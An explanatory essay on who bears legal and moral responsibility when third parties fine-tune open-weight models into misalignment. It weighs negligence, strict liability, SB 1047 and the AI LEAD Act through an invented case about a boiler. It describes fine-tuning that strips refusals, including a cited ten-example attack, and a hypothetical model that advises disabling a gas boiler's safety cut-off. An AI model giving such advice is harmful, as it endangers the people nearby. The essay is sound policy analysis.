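# Who is responsible when third parties fine-tune open-weight models into misalignment

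## Open weights, fine-tuning and what "responsible" can mean

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Moonshot, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Amazon have all released such models. People who download one often fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. Much of this is ordinary customisation, but some fine-tuning removes the model's refusals of dangerous requests, and some unintentionally makes the model behave badly. In both of these cases the model becomes misaligned, meaning that its behaviour departs from what the original developer trained it to do and to refuse. When such a model contributes to an injury, those who could be held responsible include the person who altered it, the company that published it and the businesses that passed it on. There is also a case for public review before release, similar to the review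 of some hazardous biological research.

### What a developer gives away with the weights

A model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs. In the function y = 3x + 1, the numbers 3 and 1 determine the output for any x. A language model has a vast number of these parameters, usually called weights. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, explains how training sets them. The weights start out more or less random. A learning algorithm gives the model the opening words of a sentence, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. After a huge number of repetitions, the model predicts text well but can do little else.

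Fine-tuning further adjusts the same weights, usually with a much smaller and more selective set of examples. Developers use it to teach a model to answer legal questions, write in a certain style, or refuse to give advice on building weapons. The tendency to refuse is therefore learned and stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, and anyone who has the weights can remove it with more training.

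Companies that keep their weights private can also filter requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts, because their customers reach the model through a website or a programming interface. Few of these measures work after an open release. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a developer can publish filters alongside the weights, but anyone running the model can easily disable them.

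They also compare two OpenAI models to show why releasing weights cannot be undone. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. A developer can take down its own copy of an open-weight model, but it cannot repair or monitor the copies on other people's machines.

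A developer may not fully know what its model can do when it releases the weights. Ramakrishnan points out that a little fine-tuning or some added software can raise a model's performance considerably, and that the best ways of doing so may be discovered only after the weights are public. This matters legally because liability often depends on what a defendant could have foreseen at the time.

The permanence also has benefits, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). Users can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it to their own tasks and rely on it to stay the same, because no provider can alter or withdraw it. Some safety research also needs direct access to weights. A rule that made releases recallable would remove some of these benefits.

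"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the description of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Someone can therefore change a model thoroughly without knowing what data it was trained on.

Open-weight models are now strong. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured their lag on 3 December as the number of days since a public closed model first reached the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 93 days behind, and Amazon Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind. The lag looks longer in computer security, where *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, put it at six to seven months in October. Even so, GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight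 model on that measure, turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 for each of six releases.

### The people in the chain

With a closed model, one company usually trains the system, controls access to it and decides when to change it. Open weights split up those powers, as Dries Buytaert, founder of the web-publishing project Drupal, observes in *Responsibility follows control* (2026). The *original developer* trains the model, tests it and decides whether to publish it. A *modifier* fine-tunes or otherwise changes the published weights. A *host* stores, distributes or runs others' models, and decides which files to check and what to tell visitors about their origin. A *deployer* uses a model in a product and decides what data and tools the model can reach and when a person must approve its actions. The other parties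 are the product's users and the *victim*, who may never have dealt with any of the others.

An invented case makes the competing views easier to compare. A lab trains a chat model to refuse dangerous requests and publishes the weights. A hobbyist downloads the model, fine-tunes it and uploads the result to a public repository, which distributes it. A small firm builds the hobbyist's version into an assistant that answers landlords' questions about repairs. A landlord acts on one of its answers about a gas boiler, and carbon monoxide poisons a visitor to the building.

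In the deliberate version, the hobbyist trains the model on examples of complying with harmful requests until it stops refusing, and advertises it as unrestricted. The landlord wants to frighten a tenant into leaving. He asks the model how to disable the boiler's safety cut-off without leaving traces, and it gives him instructions that the lab's own model would have refused to give.

In the accidental version, the hobbyist wants a better repair adviser and trains the model on a few thousand ordinary questions and answers about heating and plumbing. Nothing in the data looks dangerous, but the training disrupts what the lab taught the model earlier. When a landlord asks in good faith about a boiler that keeps shutting itself off, the assistant tells him to bypass the cut-off.

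Both kinds of modification happen in practice. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards. They also cite experiments in which benign fine-tuning brought out harmful behaviour in models that had been relatively safe when released. Many modifiers will fall between these two cases. A hobbyist who has read that harmless data can weaken refusals, and still uploads a fine-tuned model without testing it, is careless even though they intend no harm.

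### Blame, liability and prevention

Calling someone responsible for the visitor's injury can mean at least three things. It can be a moral judgement, which depends largely on what the person knew, intended or should have considered. It can be a legal finding, made after the harm, that the person must compensate the victim. Or it can mean that the person had a duty to act beforehand, for example by testing a model or submitting it for review. This duty can exist even if no one is ever hurt.

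American rules on drinking and driving, which Buytaert uses as a model for regulating AI, show how the three senses of "responsible" differ. Most people would blame the drunk driver for a crash. In many states the victim can also recover money from a bar that served the driver when he was visibly intoxicated. The bar also needs a licence, which the state can take away even if no customer has crashed. The driver and the bar can both be responsible, because each answers for something different.

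People arguing about open-weight models often switch between meanings of "responsible". In the deliberate version, it may be fair to blame the hobbyist morally, but that doesn't settle whether the lab should have tested how easily its safeguards could be removed. A good argument for making the lab pay also doesn't show that the lab behaved badly, since the law sometimes makes careful people pay. In the accidental version, it may be that nobody deserves much blame, even though the visitor is just as badly hurt.

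Liability can also undermine prevention. The threat of lawsuits gives developers a reason to take care, but Ramakrishnan argues that it also discourages them from investigating and disclosing risks, since what they find could later be used against them. He defends a role for the courts but concludes that regulation before harm occurs is urgently necessary.

### Negligence, strict liability and the intervening act

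The legal terms below come from American tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation. Other legal systems have their own tests.

*Negligence* is causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. The visitor would have to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and fell short of it, and that this failure caused her injury. She need not have signed anything or used the product, because a company owes the duty to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk, according to an essay in Lawfare, an online legal publication. According to Ramakrishnan, negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. The duty generally covers bodily injury and property damage, but it covers financial loss and emotional distress only in narrow circumstances. If the assistant had only talked a stranger out of her savings, her claim would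 be much harder to bring.

*Strict liability* removes the need to prove fault. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* gives the example of a neighbour's dog that gets through the fence and damages a car. The neighbour has to pay, however well he built the fence. Under the same rule, the lab would have to compensate the visitor even if it had run every sensible test before release. She would still have to connect her injury to what the lab did.

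The other people in the chain matter most to that connection. An *intervening act* is something another person does after the defendant's conduct and before the harm. If it breaks the legal chain, lawyers call it a superseding cause, and the earlier party is not liable even if it was careless. The idea fits common intuition. *Negligence Liability for Crimes and Intentional Torts Committed by Others*, an article in the Tulane Law Review, describes first-year law students who typically doubt that a merely negligent party should ever pay for what a mugger or a drunk driver did.

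Courts once treated any crime by a third party as breaking the chain of causation, but they now make a large exception for wrongdoing that the defendant could have foreseen. In *Ekberg v. Greene*, a 1978 case about a negligently installed heater or a badly secured restroom, the Colorado Supreme Court stated the general rule that a third party's reasonably foreseeable crime does not protect the defendant from liability. The Colorado Supreme Court (2024), recounting a lower court's reasoning in a rescuer's suit against a cab company, added that the harm must also fall within the range of risks that the defendant's conduct foreseeably created.

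Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025), a standard jury instruction, a defendant seeking to avoid responsibility must prove that a third party committed an intentional or criminal act after the defendant's own conduct. The defendant must also prove that it did not know, and could not reasonably have foreseen, that another person would be likely to exploit the situation to commit "this type of act".

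In the deliberate version, the landlord's tampering is the clearest candidate for an intentional tort or crime. The hobbyist's training run is harder to classify, because removing refusals from a downloaded model is intentional without obviously being a tort or a crime in itself. What the lab could foresee depends largely on how broadly a court describes the act. The lab could hardly call it unforeseeable that somebody would strip the safeguards and somebody else would use the result to hurt people. It could far more plausibly claim that it couldn't foresee a landlord sabotaging a boiler. A torts textbook on Open Casebook treats how generally to frame what must be foreseeable as a standing difficulty in the law of causation.

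The Judicial Council of California quotes a further limit on the lab's defense from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law: if the likelihood of a third party's act is what made the defendant's conduct negligent, that act does not excuse the defendant. Suppose the visitor argues that the lab was careless because it published a capable model whose safeguards were easy to remove. If she proves this, the lab cannot claim that their removal, or the misuse that followed, was a superseding cause. The dispute is therefore about whether releasing the model was careless, and in deciding that, a court can weigh the benefits of openness against the risk.

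The defence may also work differently in a claim about a defective product. In *Collins v. Navistar*, a 2013 case over a truck windshield, a California appeal court held that the jury instruction did not suit a claim of defective design, because the person who threw concrete at the truck was not taking advantage of the defect. Courts have not settled whether a model is a product. Ramakrishnan finds that no state court has clearly resolved the question for software, and he expects product liability law not to cover many open releases because they involve no commercial sale.

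California's instruction protects a defendant only where the later act was intentional or criminal, and a hobbyist who accidentally misaligned a model by training it on plumbing questions committed no such act. The Connecticut Supreme Court (2019) similarly kept the superseding-cause doctrine for criminally reckless conduct, having earlier abolished it for later acts that were merely negligent. The defence is therefore less useful to the lab when the modifier meant well than when he set out to strip the safeguards. The lab's better answer to the visitor would be that it took reasonable care, which depends on how much anyone knew, when it released the weights, about the harm that fine-tuning on harmless data can cause.

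## The case that whoever modifies the model is responsible

The lab could simply tell the visitor that somebody else changed the model and that the changed model led to her injury, rather than defend its own care. On this view, whoever modifies the weights takes over responsibility for how the model behaves from then on, and the lab answers only for the version it published.

### Choice, control and the chance to test

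The hobbyist could have used the lab's model as it was. Instead, he picked the training data, decided when to stop training and decided to upload the result. In the deliberate version, he also chose the behaviour that later did the damage, because he wanted a model that never refuses.

Until he published the new model, he controlled it completely. He could have kept it on his own computer, repaired it or attached a warning. The lab had tested only its own weights, and his training produced different ones that nobody had examined. He could have tested the model by asking it the same dangerous questions before and after training and comparing the answers, which would have told him a good deal about what had changed.

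The lab had none of these opportunities, because it cannot monitor copies on other people's machines. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face and 20 other organisations campaign for open release, but they concede in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter dated 24 July 2026, that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

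That concession helps the lab only after release. Before then the lab had full control, and it gave that up knowing it could not get it back. Anyone who wants to hold only the modifier responsible therefore has to explain why publishing the weights should not make the lab responsible too. The usual explanation is that the lab made a general-purpose tool.

### The tool-maker argument

Nobody expects hammer manufacturers to pay for burglaries committed with their hammers, even though they know some will happen. Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, describes it as a well-established principle that companies are not liable for what third parties do with legally marketed products. An open-weight model has even more uses than a hammer, including translating letters, tutoring children, writing software and advising on boilers. A lab that was liable for every use would therefore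 be responsible for the conduct of strangers in almost every trade.

The developer would also struggle to pay for that insurance. A hammer manufacturer can add the expected cost of lawsuits to the price of each hammer, but a developer that gives its weights away has no price to raise. Its safest response to heavy liability would be to stop publishing weights, which would hurt everyone who uses them well.

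The prediction that liability would end open release is a much stronger argument against strict liability than against negligence. Under strict liability, a lab's only sure way to avoid paying damages would be not to release the model, while under negligence it could avoid them by taking reasonable care when releasing it.

### What open release is worth

The signers of the July letter claim that open-weight models benefit research, defence and competition. Outside researchers can examine the models, find their weaknesses and build better safeguards. Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability to detect and rehearse attacks. Startups, universities and public bodies can build on a strong model without training one or paying top prices for every task. The signers add that if a few companies held all the advanced models, each would be a single point of failure.

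In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) makes a similar case for poorer countries. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the specialised chips AI needs. A country without such chips cannot train an advanced model, but it can download a smaller one and adapt it to local needs on ordinary servers.

The signers support their claims mainly by analogy with open-source software, where public inspection of the code has often made it safer. The analogy is weaker for stripped safeguards, because people who run a program usually want its flaws fixed, while someone who has removed a model's refusals wants them to stay removed. The point about competition is stronger, and it also applies internationally. Moonshot, a Chinese company, makes the best open-weight model, and American courts may find it hard to make a foreign developer pay. Heavy liability could therefore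 fall mostly on American developers, whose open-weight models are already further behind.

The signers also have money at stake. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that none of the first signers sold access to a closed frontier model, and that the letter came four days after reports of a renewed push in Washington to ban Chinese models. But commercial interest does not explain all of the support, since Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, signed within days, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic had not signed by 27 July. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signers by 2 August.

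None of this is an endorsement of modifier responsibility, since the letter doesn't cover liability or who should compensate victims. Its signers ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", which is compatible with making a careless developer pay for harm.

### Fine-tuning attacks on closed models

Gomes argues that restricting release would miss the real weakness, which is fine-tuning itself. The evidence is a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues undid safety training with as few as ten harmful examples. They succeeded with Llama-2, an open-weight model from Meta, and with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune through its API. The attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20. Gomes concludes that the danger extends to any model that customers can fine-tune, so a rule about publishing weights would leave much of it in place. If fine-tuning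 is the dangerous act, it is natural to hold the person who does it responsible.

The experiment shows that closed models are vulnerable to the same attack, but their developers can do more about it. A company that fine-tunes a model for a customer holds both the training data and the finished model, so it can screen the data, test the result, refuse to run it and close the account. A lab that has published its weights can do none of this. The comparison may even weaken the view that only the modifier is responsible, because it suggests that a company offering fine-tuning as a service has duties of its own.

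Gomes also expects restrictions to drive users towards foreign providers and informal channels, where there is less oversight. Much of the evidence for this is the smuggling of export-controlled chips, including by one network that moved at least $160 million worth. This evidence is indirect, but weights are far easier to copy and hide than chips.

Gomes does not want to leave everything to the modifier either. The paper's main remedy is to build controls into the chips that train and run models, for example by having them keep a signed record of large training runs. It places legal liability for stripped safeguards on the deployers of modified models.

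### The White House recommendations

The clearest official statement of this view is in the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026). It recommends that Congress stop states from regulating AI development and says states should not be allowed to "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models".

In the deliberate version, this would help the lab, because the landlord broke the law. In the accidental version, the hobbyist and the landlord both meant well and may have broken no law, so the lab could not clearly rely on it. The protection is uncertain even in the deliberate version, because the White House would let states keep enforcing laws of general applicability against AI developers, which may include ordinary negligence law. An order to compensate a victim may also not count as a penalty.

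The recommendation does not define "AI developers" either. A hobbyist who trains and publishes a modified model could claim to be one, and a rule meant to leave responsibility with the modifier would then protect the hobbyist too.

Tran adds that nobody has settled where a product's design ends and a third party's conduct begins. If a state required open-weight developers to make their safeguards hard to remove, the state would call this a design rule, but a developer sued for breaking it could argue that the state was punishing it for what modifiers did. Tran expects states to respond to such a federal rule with narrower laws that are easier to defend.

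The recommendations have no legal force. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) call them a "legislative wish list" in *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. Congress may be moving the other way. A Senate draft described in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) would override state AI laws, as the White House wants, but would also place a duty of care on AI firms. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that Democrats have been preparing bills that cover company liability since winning both chambers in November.

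### The gun makers' protection

Cooper and colleagues compare the White House proposal to the statute Congress passed in 2005 to protect gun makers. The statute (*Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms*, 2022) bars most civil suits against gun makers and sellers over harm from someone else's criminal or unlawful misuse of their products. Congress stated in its findings that these businesses should not be liable when their products "function as designed and intended" and a criminal misuses them.

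The statute has six exceptions. Victims can sue a seller that supplied a gun to someone it should have known was likely to use it dangerously, or that was negligent because it broke a safety law. They can sue a maker or seller that knowingly broke a law on sales or marketing, if the violation was a proximate cause of the harm. The statute also allows claims for breach of contract or warranty, claims against people convicted of certain illegal transfers, and enforcement of federal gun law by the Attorney General. Finally, it allows claims over defects in design or manufacture when someone used the gun as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way, unless the gun was fired in a deliberate criminal act, which the law treats as the sole proximate cause of the harm.

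In June 2025 the Supreme Court applied the statute and unanimously rejected Mexico's suit accusing American gun makers of aiding illegal sales to traffickers. The law firm Weil (2025) summarises the ruling as holding that a merchant does not aid a crime merely by knowing that some customers will misuse its goods, but must knowingly take steps to promote the crime. This is close to the tool-maker argument, but the Court was deciding what counts as aiding and abetting, and a negligence claim does not require proof that the defendant took part in a crime.

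Gun makers still lose some cases. Everytown Law (2026), which publishes a guide for people suing the industry, tells lawyers that plaintiffs "can and do win". A Senate discussion draft from June, the *Stopping Harmful and Outrageous Torts Act* (2026), would rewrite the statute's definitions and have courts dismiss pending suits that it bars.

This protection would not carry over directly to AI labs. A gun manufacturer must hold a federal licence to qualify, while American developers need no comparable licence to publish weights. Congress also noted in its findings that other laws already regulated guns heavily, and it relied on the constitutional right to bear arms. It acted because cities, states and private groups were already suing gun makers, which suggests that the gun makers did not trust ordinary law to protect them.

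Even if Congress copied the statute for AI, the two versions of the boiler case would have different outcomes. The landlord's sabotage was a crime, so the statute would probably bar a claim that easily removed safeguards are a design defect. In the accidental version, no one used the model to commit a crime, so the visitor could still sue the lab.

### The British offence of adapting a model

In Britain, criminal law mainly targets the modifier when a model is adapted to create child sexual abuse images. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt a thing, including a computer program, for use in creating these images. Possessing or supplying such a generator is also an offence, and the maximum sentence is five years in prison.

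The government says in its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* that offenders take ordinary image models, train them on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the retrained models. It says the Act's offence "will not criminalise AI developers". However, the Act contains no general exemption for developers. They are not liable because they did not make their models for this use, and a developer that did would be guilty.

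People who possess or supply a generator have a defence if they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was, but people who make or adapt one do not, presumably because they know what they made it for. A host that unknowingly stores a user's generator commits no offence if it removes the file promptly after learning what the file is. Parliament therefore placed duties on others as well as the modifier.

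Section 72 did not take effect when the Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, and in late August the official text still listed it as not yet in force. A note by the law firm DWF lists "image generators" among the changes now in force, but this may refer to the Act's separate offence on tools that create fake nude images.

The offence works because almost nobody has a good reason to adapt a model for this purpose. By contrast, a researcher might remove a model's refusals in general to study how safeguards fail. The British approach therefore supports punishing people who turn a model into a tool for a specific crime. It offers little help with hobbyists who only want a model that answers everything, and none with those who modify a model for a harmless purpose, such as getting better plumbing advice.

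### Modifiers who cannot be found, cannot pay or could not have known

A right to sue the modifier does little for a victim who cannot find him. The British factsheet mentions an anonymous webpage with links to adapted models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims of abuse. Other modifiers are easy to trace but have no money, so the visitor might win her case against the hobbyist and never collect anything.

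Defenders of the view reply that the original developer does not become responsible just because the modifier gets away, any more than a crowbar's manufacturer becomes liable when a burglar escapes. The visitor can also sue the firm that put the hobbyist's model into its assistant, since that firm can be found and may have insurance. Prosecutors can punish a modifier who has no money.

This reply is good on blame but weaker on compensation and prevention. Someone with nothing to lose has little reason to fear a lawsuit, and Gomes accepts that liability influences commercial actors but leaves non-commercial misuse unaddressed. If the landlord had used the hobbyist's model directly, there would have been no firm to sue. The view therefore needs another way to protect victims, such as criminal penalties or a public compensation fund.

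It is harder to hold someone responsible for making a model dangerous by accident. The case against the modifier rested on choice, control and the chance to test, but an accidental modifier did not choose the dangerous behaviour and may not have known to test for it. A lab with research staff is far more likely to know that harmless training data can weaken refusals.

The best reply is that negligence law already allows for this, because what counts as reasonable care changes as knowledge spreads. Now that published experiments show the effect, failing to check for it is harder to excuse. It would be harder still if the lab published a clear warning and a simple set of tests with the weights. But if the hobbyist's responsibility depends on what the lab told him, the lab has at least a duty to inform him of the risk.

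Strict liability for modifiers would avoid the problem of knowledge, but students, small firms and researchers would have to pay for harm they could not have foreseen, and many would stop adapting models. This would work against the aim of the tool-maker argument, which is to protect labs so that people can adapt models freely.

### The verdict on the boiler case

In the deliberate version, the landlord who sabotaged the boiler bears most of the blame on this view, and the hobbyist bears some for helping make the sabotage possible. The hobbyist may object that he, like the lab, published a general tool that a stranger misused. His defence is weaker than the lab's because he removed the feature that would have stopped the landlord and advertised the model as unrestricted. The firm should answer for building that model into a product for landlords, but the lab owes the visitor nothing.

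In the accidental version, the hobbyist is responsible if a reasonable person publishing a repair adviser would have tested it for dangerous advice, and the firm is responsible if it gave landlords the assistant without testing it. Neither deserves as much blame as the hobbyist in the deliberate version. The lab again owes nothing, since its own model did not give the advice. If the hobbyist and the firm both took reasonable care, the visitor bears the cost of her injury.

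## The case that the original developer is responsible

People who would hold the lab responsible object that holding only the hobbyist responsible can leave the visitor with nothing. They can agree that the hobbyist did wrong, but they think the lab also owes the visitor something because of what it knew and could still do on the day it published the weights.

### The argument step by step

The argument begins with foreseeability. People have already stripped the safeguards from thousands of open-weight models, so a lab that publishes weights today knows that some of its users will do the same, even if it doesn't know which ones. The law can similarly hold a bar liable if it keeps serving drunk customers and one of them crashes, even though the bar didn't know which one would.

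A lab cannot recall model weights after releasing them. If someone downloads the weights and misuses them at home, the lab was the last party other than the wrongdoer that could have prevented the harm.

Third, the modifier often cannot pay for the damage. The economist Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that people whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause have too little reason to be careful. A hobbyist with $5,000 in savings can lose only $5,000, whether his model does $50,000 of damage or $50 million.

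The lab can keep dangerous material out of the training data, try to break its own safeguards before release, warn users about what fine-tuning does, or withhold the weights. It can also buy insurance. Supporters conclude that the lab should pay for the harm, since liability will change its behaviour but not that of a hobbyist who fine-tunes the model.

Some of these steps are weaker than others. Foreseeability is easy to show for deliberate removal, but for accidental misalignment it depends on what researchers knew when the lab released the model. The lab was the last party able to prevent the harm in cases of private misuse, but not in the boiler case, where the firm could have tested the assistant before any landlord used it. The hobbyist's poverty is not by itself a reason for the lab to pay. Employers pay for injuries their employees carelessly cause, but an employer directs the work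 and profits from it, while the lab has never heard of the hobbyist. The argument therefore depends mostly on its last step, that the lab is well placed to reduce the risk.

### Who can avoid the harm most cheaply

Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar and later a federal judge, gave this idea its standard form in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), arguing that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on the "least-cost avoider", whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on technology policy, raised the same idea in *Liability Rules and Standards* when it asked whether some AI actors should bear more responsibility because they can better identify and reduce risks.

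Negligence law has a related test, which Judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A party is careless if it skips a precaution whose cost, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose people publish 1,000 fine-tuned versions of the lab's model, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to a $5 million injury. The expected loss is $500 per version, or $500,000 in total. If the lab could halve the risk by spending $200,000 on stronger safeguards, it would be careless not to, because that would prevent $250,000 of expected harm. But if each modifier could also halve the risk with a $50 safety test, the same reduction would cost only $50,000 in total.

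These figures are invented, but the comparison is realistic for people who misalign a model by accident, since they would run a cheap test if they knew they needed one. People who do it deliberately would never run the test, because they want the refusals gone. The economic case for making the lab pay is therefore strongest when the misalignment is deliberate, which is also when the hobbyist deserves the most blame. When it is accidental, the cheapest way for the lab to help may be to publish a warning and a ready-made test with the weights.

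The argument also depends on the lab having a precaution that works. If fine-tuning can defeat any refusal, the lab can only limit what the model knows or keep the weights private. Limiting knowledge is plausible for biological weapons, since most users would never notice the gap. It wouldn't work for boiler repair, because a model that doesn't understand safety cut-offs can't help anyone repair a boiler. The lab is therefore a plausible least-cost avoider for a few catastrophic dangers but a poor one for most everyday hazards.

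### What negligence law already requires

In *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), a primer from the research organisation RAND, Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey concluded that tort law already poses a significant legal risk to developers who take inadequate care in building, testing, storing or deploying advanced models. A developer that falls short of the industry's leading practices, such as rigorous adversarial testing and robust safeguards against misuse, may greatly increase its exposure to liability.

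They were less certain about misuse by third parties. Developers face a real risk of liability there too, but courts have little precedent to follow and states may reach very different answers. A lab that publishes weights could therefore owe damages in one state but not another for the same kind of accident.

The comparison with leading practice could matter a good deal to the visitor. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for dangerous tasks before releasing it, to see how harmful a modified version could become. Once one developer has done this, a lawyer can ask why another did not. A lab could also be found at fault even if its competitors were equally lax. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court found tugboat owners at fault for lacking working radios, even though few tugs carried them at the time.

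The visitor would still have to identify what the lab should have done differently and show that doing so would probably have prevented her injury. That is difficult when the company holds the evidence and research on safeguards is still new. A negligence rule also does little for victims if the lab took every reasonable precaution and the release was dangerous anyway.

### Gabriel Weil's case for strict liability

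Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that negligence is too weak for the most serious dangers. A negligence suit usually depends on whether the defendant skipped a known precaution. With advanced AI, the most valuable precaution may be safety research that nobody has done yet, or a decision to wait. Courts are bad at judging whether a company should have done either. If the company must pay for the harm whether or not it was negligent, it has a reason to make that judgment itself.

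Weil therefore wants courts to treat training and deploying advanced AI as an *abnormally dangerous activity*, a legal category that already includes blasting with explosives. American courts impose strict liability on such activities when they remain highly risky despite reasonable care and are not in common use. That description fits a model that could help someone cause a pandemic much better than one that gives plumbing advice.

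Even strict liability fails for the largest disasters, because no company can pay for harm that exceeds its assets and insurance, and after a great enough catastrophe there may be no working court to order payment. A company that thinks only about future court judgments will ignore the part of the risk that it could never be made to pay for. Weil proposes charging for that part earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases where the company came close to causing a much larger disaster.

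As a simplified example, suppose a release creates a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $10 million. No one could collect damages after such a disaster. The same release also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a smaller, related accident, after which the company could still pay. To make the company take the full $10 million into account in advance, a court would have to add $1 billion in punitive damages to the smaller case ($10 million ÷ 0.01).

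American law makes this hard because courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. The Supreme Court also said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above nine times the compensation will satisfy the Constitution. If the smaller accident did $5 million of harm, Weil's award would be 200 times the compensation. Judges would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened. Weil would add compulsory insurance so that insurers, who lose money if they guess wrong, do some of the estimating.

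The scheme would do little in the boiler case. A bad answer about a cut-off switch reveals almost nothing about the chance of a catastrophe, so there would be no hidden risk to charge for. A failed attempt to make a toxin with a stripped model would be a much stronger case for punitive damages. Even then, the lab could argue that the attacker's crime broke the chain of causation.

### California's SB 1047

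California's legislature passed the first major American bill to make original developers responsible for modified copies of their models. SB 1047 covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent the models and their derivatives from causing or materially enabling "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical or biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The state's Attorney General would have enforced the bill, which gave injured people no new right to compensation.

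Under the bill, a modifier would have become a developer, with the same duties as the original one, only by spending more than $10 million on fine-tuning and using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. A modifier who fell short of either threshold would have had no duties, and the original developer would have had to consider the risk from the modified copy. The training run that undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards cost less than $0.20, far below the $10 million threshold.

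The threshold made sense when someone cheaply removed a model's safeguards, because nearly all of the model's ability came from the original developer. It made less sense when someone spent $9 million teaching a model virology, because that person would have contributed much of the danger and still had no duties under the bill.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost when smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

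### The AI LEAD Act

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a much broader rule, the *AI LEAD Act*, in September 2025. The bill would apply product liability to AI systems of every size. It would let individuals, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General sue in federal court, and would cover financial, reputational and psychological harm as well as physical injury.

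The bill would settle two questions whose uncertainty currently helps open-weight developers. It defines an AI system as a product and applies to products at the time of "sale or distribution", so giving the weights away would not protect the lab. Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken express warranties. They would also be strictly liable for a product whose defect makes it unreasonably dangerous when people use or misuse it in a foreseeable way. To win a claim of careless design, the visitor would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk. In her case, that design would probably have sturdier safeguards.

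Liability for modified copies depends on whether a deployer has made a *substantial modification*, which is a deliberate change to the product's purpose, function or design that the developer had neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated when the product left its control. A developer is not strictly liable for harm caused solely by such a change, and the deployer who made it is liable as if they were the developer.

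This wording is bad for open-weight labs. Most open licences authorise fine-tuning. A lab could forbid users to remove safeguards, but it could hardly claim that it didn't anticipate the removal. The hobbyist's training would then not count as a substantial modification in either version of the boiler case, and the lab would lose the defence. The easier a safeguard is to remove, the more foreseeable its removal is, and the more responsibility stays with the lab.

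The same wording might let the hobbyist escape the rule for substantial modifications even if he stripped the refusals on purpose. The visitor could reply that he intentionally misused the model contrary to its intended use, which is another ground for holding a deployer liable. She could also argue that he is a developer himself, since the bill counts anyone who designs a product as a developer and includes fine-tuning in its definition of design. A court would probably accept one of these arguments in the deliberate version of the case, but only the second is available in the accidental version.

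The bill makes a deployer like the firm liable for a substantial modification or intentional misuse, but not for carelessly failing to test. If the visitor sued a solvent lab, the court would have to dismiss the firm from the case if asked, even though the firm could have caught the bad advice by testing. She might still sue the firm under state law, which the bill overrides only where the two conflict.

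If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer would owe whatever the developer would have owed. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes the same arrangement, in which the deployer can leave the case only if the developer is available and solvent. This partly answers the worry that liability would burden American labs and spare Chinese ones. An American firm that built its product on Moonshot's weights could have to pay for Moonshot's mistakes, which would give it a reason to choose a model whose developer it could bring to court. Foreign developers would also have to appoint an American agent to receive lawsuits before offering their models in the United States.

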